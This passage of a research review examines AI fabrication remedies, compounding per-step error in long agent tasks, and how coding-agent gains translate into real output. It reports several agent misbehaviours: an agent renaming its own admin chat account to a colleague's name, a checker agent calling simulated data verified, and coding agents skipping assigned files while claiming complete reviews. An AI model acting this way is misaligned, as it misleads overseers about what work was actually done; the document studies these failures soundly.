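The proofs also differ in what they count as a fabrication. Kalai and Vempala's 2024 forerunner of the singleton bound defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text could contain (*Innovation*, 2026). By that definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it stated something true that Wikipedia lacks. A buyer can't use any of these theorems to predict how often next year's model will fabricate, so the useful evidence comes from experiments with particular remedies.

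### Checking with a second pass

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple method on the same four models. The model answers the question twice, independently, and then checks whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it declines. The table shows the results when the question includes no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers, calculated from the published scores, could be off by a percentage point.

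| | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

GPT-5 gave 30 points fewer wrong answers and lost only 7 points of correct ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst trade-off, losing 10 points of correct answers to avoid 19 points of wrong ones. Even for Gemini 3 Pro, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least slightly more than half as much harm as a right answer does good.

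The check needs no training, so a developer could add it to an existing model. But it takes three calls to the model instead of one, and it can't catch a mistake that the model makes twice. It also lowers accuracy, which would push every one of these models down an accuracy leaderboard. When the researchers stated the scoring in the question, the check improved the score at every penalty, though with no penalty it had to choose the better of the two answers instead of declining.

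### Training a model to decline

Reinforcement learning can penalize wrong answers during training. TruthRL gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, according to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026). With these scores, answering is better on average than declining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains a separate model for each penalty, so a different threshold requires a different model.

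Training a model to decline questions when it is unsure can at most replace all its wrong answers with non-answers. GPT-5 got 49% of the SimpleQA questions right, so if it could perfectly identify those questions, it would answer them and decline the other 51%. In practice, a model can't separate the two groups perfectly, so it also declines some questions it would have answered correctly.

Researchers disagree about how much performance models lose when they are trained to say "I don't know." *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for that answer cut wrong answers substantially without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026) criticizes existing methods for making models refuse questions they could have answered and lowering overall accuracy. Both could be right, since the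 loss depends on the size of the reward and on how well the model can already distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

More recent methods aim to make the reward less crude. *CalibraRL* (2026), designed for models that retrieve documents, bases the reward for an answer partly on the model's confidence. The reward for declining depends on how often the model's other attempts at the same question were right. Across two models and three datasets, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual success by 30.8%. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trains one model to follow whatever threshold the user sets, and reports that the model largely keeps its general abilities.

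Better calibration helps users decide which answers to check. This is very useful to a doctor, but much less so to someone who just wants the answer.

### Looking the answer up

Web retrieval is the only one of the four remedies that brings in new facts, and it halved Claude Opus 4.5's average fabrication rate on HalluHard. It makes answers slower and more expensive, and the model still makes errors when it misreads a source or can't open it. Retrieval also doesn't stop models from miscounting letters. Kalai and colleagues note that under ordinary scoring, a model still scores best by guessing when the search finds nothing.

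The same training can also teach a model both to search and to abstain. *KARL* describes MASH, a 2025 method that trains a model to look for outside information when it is unsure. After training, the method can treat a search request as an "I don't know". If a search engine is attached, the same request could lead to an answer.

### When reasoning training makes guessing worse

The reinforcement learning behind reasoning models usually rewards a correct final answer and gives nothing for declining, so it has the same flaw as the leaderboards. *TIAR* (2026) argues that such rewards train a model to be a good test-taker. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that when a question has no answer, the model invents a missing condition so that it can finish. For example, given only a train's speed and asked how long the journey takes, it might make up a distance. Song and colleagues named this the "Hallucination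 Tax" in 2025.

GPT-4 showed an earlier form of the problem. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence matched its success rate well, but less well after reinforcement learning. Newer models can also guess more readily than older ones, as Claude Fable 5.1 did compared with Claude 4.1 Opus on AA-Omniscience.

Long reasoning doesn't necessarily have this effect, and the reward used in training seems to matter more. Both models in OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison reason before they answer, but one declined 1% of the questions and the other declined 52%. *Abstain-R1* trained a small 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing, and reports that the model did as well as before on answerable ones.

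### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.5 Instant

Developers often announce large reductions in hallucination. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in fields such as medicine, law and finance. It also reports 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Both figures come from internal evaluations, and OpenAI gives no absolute rates. The 52.5% reduction could be a fall from 20% of claims to 9.5%, which would leave a hospital with far more errors to catch than a fall from 2% to 0.95%.

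OpenAI also describes the new model's answers as tighter and less wordy. An answer with fewer claims will contain fewer false ones even if the error rate per claim stays the same. The flagged conversations may also favour the new model, because if the errors in them came from the old model, OpenAI was testing the old model on questions it had already failed. OpenAI also says the new model makes better decisions about when to search the web, so some of the reduction in errors could come from looking more things up.

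The reduction is probably real, since the other evidence shows changes of this size are possible without a bigger model. The exact percentages deserve little weight until someone outside OpenAI repeats the test.

### What one release can change

A developer can change how often a model guesses from one release to the next, because this takes new rewards or an extra check, not new knowledge. The share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A second pass cut GPT-5's share from 44% to 14% without any training. A release can also improve a model's use of search, which helps with facts published in a form the model can read.

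The share of questions that a model answers correctly from memory is much harder to raise. It was slightly lower for gpt-5-thinking-mini than for o4-mini, and Li's finding that factual recall depends mainly on a model's size suggests that better training alone won't raise it much. A larger gain requires a larger base model, and even that won't help with facts that were never written down, such as some people's birthdays.

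The quick gains help agents most when the missing fact is in a file or on a website they can open. An agent that guesses the name of a setting may base ten more steps on the mistake, while one that recognises that it doesn't know the name can read the manual first. If there is no manual and no one to ask, the better-calibrated agent stops, which avoids the damage but leaves the task unfinished.

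## How errors at single steps limit long tasks

An agent's wrong guess can make a whole task fail because later steps build on it, whereas a chatbot's wrong guess spoils only one answer. How much fabrication limits autonomy therefore depends on how many steps a task has, what else goes wrong in them, and whether the agent detects its mistakes.

### Multiplying the odds

Suppose that a task has N steps and the agent has to get all of them right. It does each step correctly with probability p, whatever happened earlier, and it never repairs a mistake. It gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through all N with probability:

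P(success) = p^N

To find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, we set p^N to one half and take logarithms:

N = ln(1/2) / ln(p) ≈ 0.693 / (1 − p)

The approximation works because ln(p) is close to −(1 − p) when p is close to 1.

| Per-step reliability | Steps at which success falls to one half | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | below 0.01% |
| 95% | 14 | 0.6% |
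| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.5% | 139 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |

The error rate, 1 − p, is the denominator of the formula, so halving it doubles the number of steps. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 95% adds only seven steps. Raising it from 99% to 99.5% adds 70, although it would raise the score on a test of single steps by only half a percentage point.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this arithmetic to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If fabrications were the only errors, halving them would also double the length of task an agent can finish. But the model makes two strong assumptions, that p is constant and that the agent never repairs an error. Sinha and colleagues also tested the first assumption.

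### A test with running totals

The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a model can fail only by carrying it out incorrectly. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word and must look up its number and add it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50%. Instead, the accuracy per turn, p, fell as the run went on.

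Either the growing prompt or the model's own earlier mistakes could have caused the decline. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's history. When they made every earlier total correct, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so a long prompt does some harm by itself. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy this way. When the researchers put wrong totals into the history, accuracy fell further, even in these largest models. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation will tend to follow a history full of errors with another error.

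Reasoning removed the effect in the models tested. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The setup also deleted their earlier reasoning from the prompt, which may have helped, since deleting old turns reduced the effect in models without reasoning. Asking the models without reasoning to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

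The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% success. Without writing out their reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 managed at most six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were equally likely at every step, GPT-5 would have made about one error every 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one every 540.

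That doesn't mean GPT-5 could carry out 2,000 steps of office work, because real tasks also require choosing the steps. The test's sums are also easy to split up, since numbers can be added in any order. The scoring gives no credit to a model that corrects its own mistake. Still, the experiment shows that p can change within a task and that training can stop earlier errors from lowering it.

### Half-lives

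METR's tasks don't come divided into steps, so the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used minutes of human work instead. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute, however far it has got. This chance of failing in the next unit of a task, given no failure so far, is called the hazard rate. If it is constant, each agent has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope:

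P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

As in METR's formula, t is the time a task takes a human and h is the 50% horizon. GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes would correspond to 82% reliability per minute of human work, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would correspond to 99.8%.

The model helps explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't do two days' work just by continuing. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both.

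If the model is right, the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first paper, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise. For Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio is about 0.1, a much worse fit.

If horizons double every seven months, Ord's ratio implies that agents will reach 80% success on tasks of a given length about a year after they reach 50%. With a ratio of 0.1, the delay would be almost two years.

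In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the hypothesis. A reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, had convinced him. It adds one number, the shape k:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. The best-fitting k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for the people METR timed. The table applies the formula to three workers who all have a 50% horizon of one hour.

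| Shape k | 10-minute task | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 89% | 50% | 6% | below 0.01% |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 79% | 50% | 20% | 3% |
| 0.37 (people) | 70% | 50% | 31% | 14% |

A lower k means more success on very long tasks but more failures on short ones. It also brings the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon closer to that of Opus 4.6. A k of 0.6 implies a ratio of about 0.15.

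At very high reliability, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. An agent with a one-hour 50% horizon would have a 99% horizon of 52 seconds if the hazard were constant, but about 3 seconds with a k of 0.6. METR's S-shaped curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that the two give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, and we can't determine from the data which curve to use.

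### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

A simple mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a k below 1, although the natural reading is that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has survived the start of a task. For example, the same pattern would appear if half the tasks of every length were easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half were hard, with a half-life of ten minutes, even though the hazard would be constant within each task.

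On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 93% of the time when the task is easy and 2% when it is hard, or 47% overall. On two-hour tasks it succeeds 44% of the time overall, whereas a constant overall hazard would give 0.47 squared, or about 22%. The rate falls so little because nearly all the successes come from easy tasks, which the agent seldom fails. The hazard therefore falls in the combined curve, even though it does not fall for any single task. Ord noted this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

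Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when the slope β of METR's curve is 1 or less, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards, a mixture with rising hazards and some mixtures with falling hazards can all produce exactly the same curve. β is 1 or less exactly when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, β is about 0.6 and the ratio of the horizons is 0.1. That ratio counts against Ord's single half-life, but even a more precise curve wouldn't show whether the hazard changes within a task.

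Running an agent twice on the same task can show whether the hazard is constant or rising within the task. In the example above, two runs of the same one-hour task both succeed 44% of the time, because the agent succeeds twice on most of the easy tasks and almost never on the hard ones. A single run of a two-hour task also succeeds 44% of the time. Zhao proves that these two rates are equal whenever the hazard within each task is constant. In general, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long, where k is now the shape within a task. If the rates match at less than double the length, the hazard is rising.

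When Zhao applied this to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In the older of METR's two releases, runs launched at different times pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models. The newer release is less clear. Only five leading models had enough such runs, and the runs pointed to a rising hazard for three of them. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the tasks that METR had timed with people, none of the ten leading models gave a clear result.

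These results rest on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Two runs must be independent given the task, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and METR must not have chosen which tasks to rerun based on earlier results. Reading k as a change within a task also assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is like a one-hour task. Otherwise, a k above 1 may only mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time does. The negative result, that the horizon curve can't reveal a falling hazard, is more secure because it doesn't depend on any of these assumptions.

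Repeated runs also show that agents' failures are far from random. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of runs in METR's data were unanimous, meaning that an agent either passed a task every time or failed it every time. If the runs had been independent, about 60% would have been unanimous. Retrying therefore helps less than it would if failures were random. With a reliable checker, three attempts raise an agent's success rate from 50% to 87.5% if it has a 50% chance on each attempt at every task, but leave it at 50% if it always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half. The consistent failures in METR's data look more like missing knowledge or skill than random slips.

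### Experiments that change the length

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of the same kind but different lengths. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the p^N model predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but Qwen3 30B completed only 22%. The study attributes such shortfalls to agents persisting in an error after making it.

The average of the ten models, however, fell from 76% on short tasks to only 50% on long ones and was 52% on the very longest, above the predicted 0.76⁴, or about 33%. This isn't a strict test, because averaging before taking the power makes the prediction somewhat too low, but it suggests that Qwen3 30B was not typical.

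Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine models on four kinds of synthetic task with 2 to 32 steps. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the results fitted a p^N curve, which assumes the same chance of success p at each of N steps, better than a straight line or a sudden drop. But accuracy on single steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, so a good overall fit doesn't show that p is constant.

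The results on one task also fit the constant-p model poorly. The agent had to follow a hidden chain, using a tool at each link to find the next one. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with two or four links, 20% of the time with eight and 7% with 16. If p were constant, a 20% success rate at eight links would imply 45% at four. The language models tested are also old, and few of them use reasoning.

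Mittal's forecasts for real work don't follow from the paper's stated reliability, so they are not a sound basis for planning a deployment. The paper gives an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and says that the p^N model then implies success rates of 42% on 8-step tasks and 24% on 100-step tasks. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%, and 0.61¹⁰⁰ is practically zero. The published figures may be averages over models and tasks with very different reliabilities, in which case a few highly reliable combinations would account for nearly all the success on long tasks.

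Mittal also found that shortening the history made performance decline faster with length, while Sinha and colleagues found that removing it helped. A history can contain the agent's old mistakes and information it still needs, so the effect of trimming probably depends on what gets cut. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on such tasks.

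### Mistakes that agents repair, and mistakes they repeat

Many agents can make a mistake and still complete a task. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) examined successful runs on 36 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. In 39% to 44% of those runs, depending on its training, the agent made an error and then diagnosed and fixed it.

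Repair has a simple effect on the arithmetic. If an agent fixes a share r of its errors before they do any harm, its effective error rate is:

(1 − p) × (1 − r)

If an agent gets 99% of steps right, fixing half of its errors raises its per-step reliability to 99.5%. Fixing nine out of ten raises it to 99.9%, so the agent can take 693 steps instead of 69 with about as many mistakes on average.

In practice, an error may linger before the agent finds it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step, about 60% are still going.

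It is harder to say how often real agents recover from mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes that agents make mistakes no more often on long tasks than on short ones, and that long runs fail because agents rarely catch or reverse an early mistake. This differs from the terminal-agent study partly because of selection, since researchers will find repaired mistakes in successful runs and unrepaired ones in failed runs. Neither kind of study measures what share of all mistakes agents repair.

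Wang and colleagues cite a result that comes closer, from an early coding scaffold called SWE-agent. GPT-4 eventually succeeded with 90.5% of its edits there, but once an attempt had failed, it recovered only 57.2% of the time. The lower rate doesn't show that failure made GPT-4 worse, since difficult edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

An agent's chance of recovering also depends on whether anything alerts it to the error. In another study that Wang and colleagues cite, researchers made tools return faulty results. Agents flagged the fault in 91% of trials when the tool gave an explicit error message, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Most fabrications are plausible wrong values. If an agent makes up the name of a function, the program crashes and the agent can look up the right name, but a made-up sales figure in a report causes no crash that would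 alert the agent.

One run from a simulated software company shows how long such an error can last. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague the question, addressed to Alex, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. In p^N terms, this is a couple of bad steps out of nearly a hundred, but the agent never checked whom it had asked.

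Agents and chatbots can also repeat a mistake instead of repairing it. On HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply came back in later ones, a modest effect on this test. They attribute the repetition to the same self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured. In programming, models fabricated less as the conversation went on, because users' questions narrowed from building something to fixing one function. A later step can therefore be easier than an earlier one, which is another reason to doubt a constant p.

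### Where errors enter failed runs

To estimate how much fabrication limits long tasks, we need to know how many failures begin with a fabrication. Wang and colleagues studied this in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, where several agents split a task. The runs came from two public collections, mostly of questions that require web research or calculation. For each run, they identified the earliest error that led to the failure.

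| Kind of first error | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% |
| Fabrication | 26% |
| Misread or ignored result | 11% |
| Faulty handover between agents | 8% |
| Tool or interface fault | 7% |
| Faulty instructions or outside system | 5% |

The fabrications included made-up facts, checks an agent falsely claimed to have done, and placeholders such as "path_to_local_copy" that an agent passed to a tool as if they were real. Fabrications accounted for 39% of first errors in one of the two main systems and 7% in the other, so their overall share depends heavily on which systems the sample contains.

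In the larger collection, the first error typically came 18% of the way through the run, and another two thirds of the run passed before the failure became visible. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the end, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent assigned to check the results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. A typical response was a new plan based on the same false belief.

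The study has serious limits. Claude read and classified the runs, and the researchers have not yet checked its labels against human labels for the same questions. In runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. Some disagreement is expected, because the first error and the decisive one can differ. The sample also contains only failed runs, so we can't tell how often agents use contradicting evidence when they succeed. In 16 runs, a content filter crashed the system, and the scaffold then produced an answer that no agent had given.

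### When less fabrication would lengthen tasks

Suppose that fabrication causes a share f of an agent's failures and that research removes a share g of those fabrications. If the hazard is constant and the other causes stay the same, the hazard falls by f × g, and the time horizon grows by a factor of:

1 / (1 − f × g)

| Share of failures that begin with fabrication | Horizon if research halves fabrication | Horizon if research ends it |
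|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.15 times as long | 1.35 times as long |
| 50% | 1.33 times as long | 2 times as long |
| 90% | 1.8 times as long | 10 times as long |

Based on the 26% figure from Wang and colleagues, ending fabrication entirely would lengthen the tasks agents can complete by only about a third. That equals six weeks to three months of growth at the rates METR has measured. The gain could be smaller, because about a third of the failed runs had a second, independent fault that also contributed to the failure.

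This estimate also depends on whether the hazard rises or falls during a task, which Zhao left open. Eliminating the same 26% of failures would make the horizon 1.65 times as long if the hazard falls with a k of 0.6, but only 1.16 times as long if it rises with a k of 2.

A capability jump, defined earlier as a lead of at least six months over the trend, requires a horizon about 1.9 times as long as expected if the horizon normally doubles every 196 days, and about 4.2 times as long if it doubles every 89 days. Less fabrication could produce a jump by itself only if it removed roughly half to three quarters of all failures. That is possible for work made up almost entirely of factual claims that no later step tests, such as compiling a long background report. It is unlikely for software tasks with good automated tests, which catch many made-up names, because most of the remaining failures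 have other causes.

How a developer reduces fabrication matters as much as the size of the reduction. In the p^N model, a step counts only if the agent does it correctly, so "I don't know" counts as a failed step. The second-pass check that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5 lowered its share of correct answers from 49% to 42%, so an agent that stopped whenever it declined to answer would complete slightly fewer steps than before. If it instead looked up the 44% of answers it declined to give, and found the right one nine times out of ten, it would get 82% of the steps right. These questions are unusually hard, but the same reasoning applies to easier ones.

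Fewer false reports of completed work would help in a similar way, by making mistakes more likely to be fixed. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the agents claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. If an agent skipped files but reported it, a person or a second program could send it back to finish the review.

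## How much of the measured gain reaches real work

An agent that finishes a longer benchmark task has passed an automatic check. Before an employer gains anything, the agent's developer has to be willing to release it, and people have to check its work against standards that no test covers, fit it into what already exists and decide whether it was worth making. Some of the gain can be lost at each stage. Most of the evidence comes from software, where agents spread early and project records show how far each piece of work got.

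### METR's trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of AI coding tools that METR ran in the first half of 2025. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

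Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts also expected a reduction, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The difference in speed between outside contractors and maintainers may partly explain why the slowdown occurred despite Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon. On METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If the horizon reflects a contractor's pace, it covers only 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's work. The projects in the trial were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that the result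 might not hold in other settings or for later models.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The February update (METR, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

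METR thinks the real speedup was probably larger, because many of the developers and tasks that gain most from AI were missing from the data. Some developers refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they might have had to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that take 20 hours by hand but two with AI.

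Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured effect is zero.

METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up, so a slowdown has probably turned into a speedup within a year. But the report calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

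### Twice as much code for people to review

Company records avoid some of these problems because they cover everyone's ordinary work, although nobody assigns the tools at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity, measured in pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main code. The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

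AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used coworkers' output in the same months to remove changes that affected everyone. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. These two methods probably understate an effect that builds up with use. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months.

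Pull requests also got larger, so developers weren't meeting the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the company was close to a best case, with no limits on spending and many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (stores of project code) created since 2022, compared with 12% in older ones, a gain that could have been chance. Older code may be harder to change because new work has to fit a design developed over many years, though the newer repositories also used more modern technology. The smaller gain in older repositories fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, where the projects were large and mature.

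According to a METR note listed in the *Progress Report*, many code changes that pass the SWE-bench benchmark would not be merged into a project's main code.

Pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 39% of pull requests at the start and 21% at the end. Given the output figures, this means the number with a human comment rose only from about eight to nine per developer per month, while the total per developer doubled.

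He and his colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and bug fixes didn't cluster after AI-written code. These measures would miss problems that take longer to appear, such as code that nobody at the company understands well enough to repair.

Public AI research projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, while the rate for those with traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the study weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the rate was already only about 50% before coding agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

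### From written code to released software

Even a change that passes review isn't yet a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

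| Stage | Output after adopting AI, relative to the matched developers |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone because, as Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, they can't release software directly. It may therefore miss some releases that those agents made possible.

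The pull-request figure of 2.5 times is fairly close to the 2.09 at He and colleagues' company, although the two studies used different methods. They give different impressions mainly because one measures only as far as the pull request and the other measures through to the release.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose that both inputs count equally. If X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1, the output of the stage is:

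Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If AI doubles X while H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of X would raise Y by only 26%. If the 21% gain then passes through a second stage of the same kind, it shrinks to about 9%. In this model, a better code-writing agent soon stops helping unless people have more time for the later stages or AI takes over some of that work.

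Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

App marketplaces also miss software that companies build for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey with 1,719 responses. In it, 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because it could build the functions with coding agents. Public data may therefore miss some of the benefit. But the survey doesn't show how much money was involved or whether the replacements work well, and purchased software's share of US investment has risen.

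### Automated research at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers want agents to do AI research, partly because this could help the agents improve faster. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI used its own metrics to judge that it had reached the goal, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

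By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. But humans intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. So agents finished fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help, whatever their success rate.

The intervention figure is rough because a one-line hint and the rescue of a whole design count the same. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded those with an uncertain outcome. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says overall research progress probably won't keep pace with the individual measures.

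In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, but the rise is steep enough that some real change seems likely. However, the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

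The company also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to convert this into research output. He concluded that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output under all the economic models he considered (Kwa, 2026), though others at METR disagree. His conclusion assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before. This is doubtful, because lines of code rose far more than any later measure of output among the developers that Demirer and colleagues studied.

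### A research question without an automatic score

An agent improving a known metric has a clear goal, but an agent doing a research project must also decide what evidence would answer the question and when the answer is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this, using the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers, and the researchers who wrote them knew the questions well enough to judge the agents' work in detail.

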